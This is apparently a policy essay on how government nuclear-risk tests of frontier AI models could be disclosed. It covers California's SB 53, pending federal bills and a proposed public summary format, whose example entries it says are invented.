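An agency could make late release more trustworthy by publishing a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day the test ends. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the contents if the agency first added a long random number to the file. When the agency released the complete file, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had rewritten the report. This check would not catch errors in the original, and it would not work on a redacted copy unless the agency had hashed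 each passage separately.

### What California law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. These summaries cover the assessments carried out under the developers' own safety frameworks, and must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

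The law counts expert-level help with making a nuclear weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". This exclusion would cover a model that copied a textbook, but probably not one that combined scattered facts into a workable plan.

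It is less clear whether the law covers a test by the NNSA. A company could argue that such a test is the government's assessment, not one made under the company's own framework. Even if the law applies, it requires only a summary, and a verdict alone might be enough.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets companies redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. In a lawsuit, the state's Attorney General could compare that information with the published version. The retained information would be less useful for checking a nuclear test, because the NNSA gives the company only high-level results and keeps the rest.

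A clause near the end of the act, which may matter more, makes the act inapplicable to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If Anthropic's agreement with the NNSA prohibits it from publishing any results, the agreement could override the state's requirement, even for unclassified results. The NNSA could avoid this by including a right to publish a short summary in its agreements.

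The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. A company that misrepresented a classified result would break the law, but state officials without clearances would struggle to prove it.

Models that a company uses only internally get less public scrutiny. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed risk assessments of internal use from a state bill's public disclosure requirements. Companies now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

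The lack of a nuclear section in Anthropic's recent system cards does not by itself show that the company broke the law. It may have made no relevant assessment, or published a summary elsewhere. Anthropic says in the February Risk Report that it addresses California's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. But a reader who consults only the cards cannot tell whether an assessment found nothing or never took place.

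### The federal bills

Two bills in Congress would set national rules, but neither had become law by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, independent audits and incident reports among its requirements, and Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* adds that large developers would have to provide transparency reports.

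Those requirements could lead companies to publish many documents without any results. Anthropic's public 2025 system cards mentioned nuclear risk but contained no nuclear findings. A company could also announce that it had passed an audit that stayed private. To make results public, a law would have to specify which findings belong in the published report, whether they include those of government testers, and what a company must say about anything it leaves out.

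*Congress moves at tech pace* traces the bill to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. As Transformer described that draft, CAISI would license auditors, and companies would have to hire one but would not have to follow its advice. If an audit went unpublished, neither the law nor public pressure would make the company act on it.

The second bill is the SAFE AI Act, which three House members from both parties outlined in November. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise safety frameworks, incident reporting, more transparency and "an outside set of eyes". The announcement does not specify whether companies or the government would have to publish evaluation results. The sponsors say the bill would set a minimum that state laws could exceed, so California's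 publication requirements could remain in force. They are still asking for comments, so critics could propose a rule on classified tests.

### What a short public summary could contain

None of these laws or proposals sets out a format for reporting a secret test of an AI model for nuclear risks. The table below illustrates one, and all its entries are invented.

| Item | Invented entry | What it could reveal |
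|---|---|---|
| Model version | Example-4, on sale since 2 March | An unreleased product, if the agency published too early |
| Test dates | 2–20 February | The launch schedule, if the agency published too early |
| Safeguards | Off | How much an attacker would gain by removing them |
| Testers | 12 people, 900 hours in total | The size of the agency's effort |
| Threshold | The model helps engineers without weapons experience complete a step they could not complete using public sources | Very little, if it names no step |
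| Verdict | Not met | Which model to choose, if the verdict were "met" |
| Dissent | Two of the 12 testers thought the model met the threshold | That the model may be close to the threshold |
| Outside check | A laboratory that took no part read the full report and agreed with the verdict | Nothing about weapons |

Publishing the first two items is harmless once the model is on sale, and it lets readers check that the agency tested the version people are using. Readers who know the state of the safeguards can tell whether "not met" describes what the model knows or only what it refuses to answer.

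Outsiders can judge how hard the agency looked by the number of testers. Suppose each tester has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous ability, independently of the others. A team of two would miss it 64% of the time, but a team of 12 would miss it only about 7% of the time. In practice, testers with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the larger team would miss it somewhat more often than that.

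A threshold that names a technical step could reveal which part of the work matters most. A safer threshold describes who the model is helping and what they could do without it. Readers could still object that the threshold was too high, as they can with Anthropic's biology trials.

Reporting dissent is useful because a unanimous verdict and a vote of ten to two deserve different amounts of trust. But in a small team, colleagues might work out who disagreed, and testers who feared this might keep quiet. The agency could collect the judgements anonymously and publish the number of votes on each side, but it should not publish the reasons, which might identify the dangerous answers.

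The verdict is the most sensitive item, especially when it changes. If Example-4 did not meet the threshold and Example-4.1 did, someone with access to both could ask them the same questions and study the answers that differed. The agency would therefore need to delay the second verdict until the developer had strengthened the safeguards. But if it delayed only bad verdicts, outsiders could infer a bad verdict from the delay.

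The agency could blur this signal by also delaying some reassuring verdicts at random. Suppose one model in ten meets the threshold, and the agency delays all of those verdicts and a fifth of the others. Only about 36% of the delayed verdicts would then be bad. Customers would wait longer for verdicts on some safe models, but they would eventually get one for every model the agency tested.
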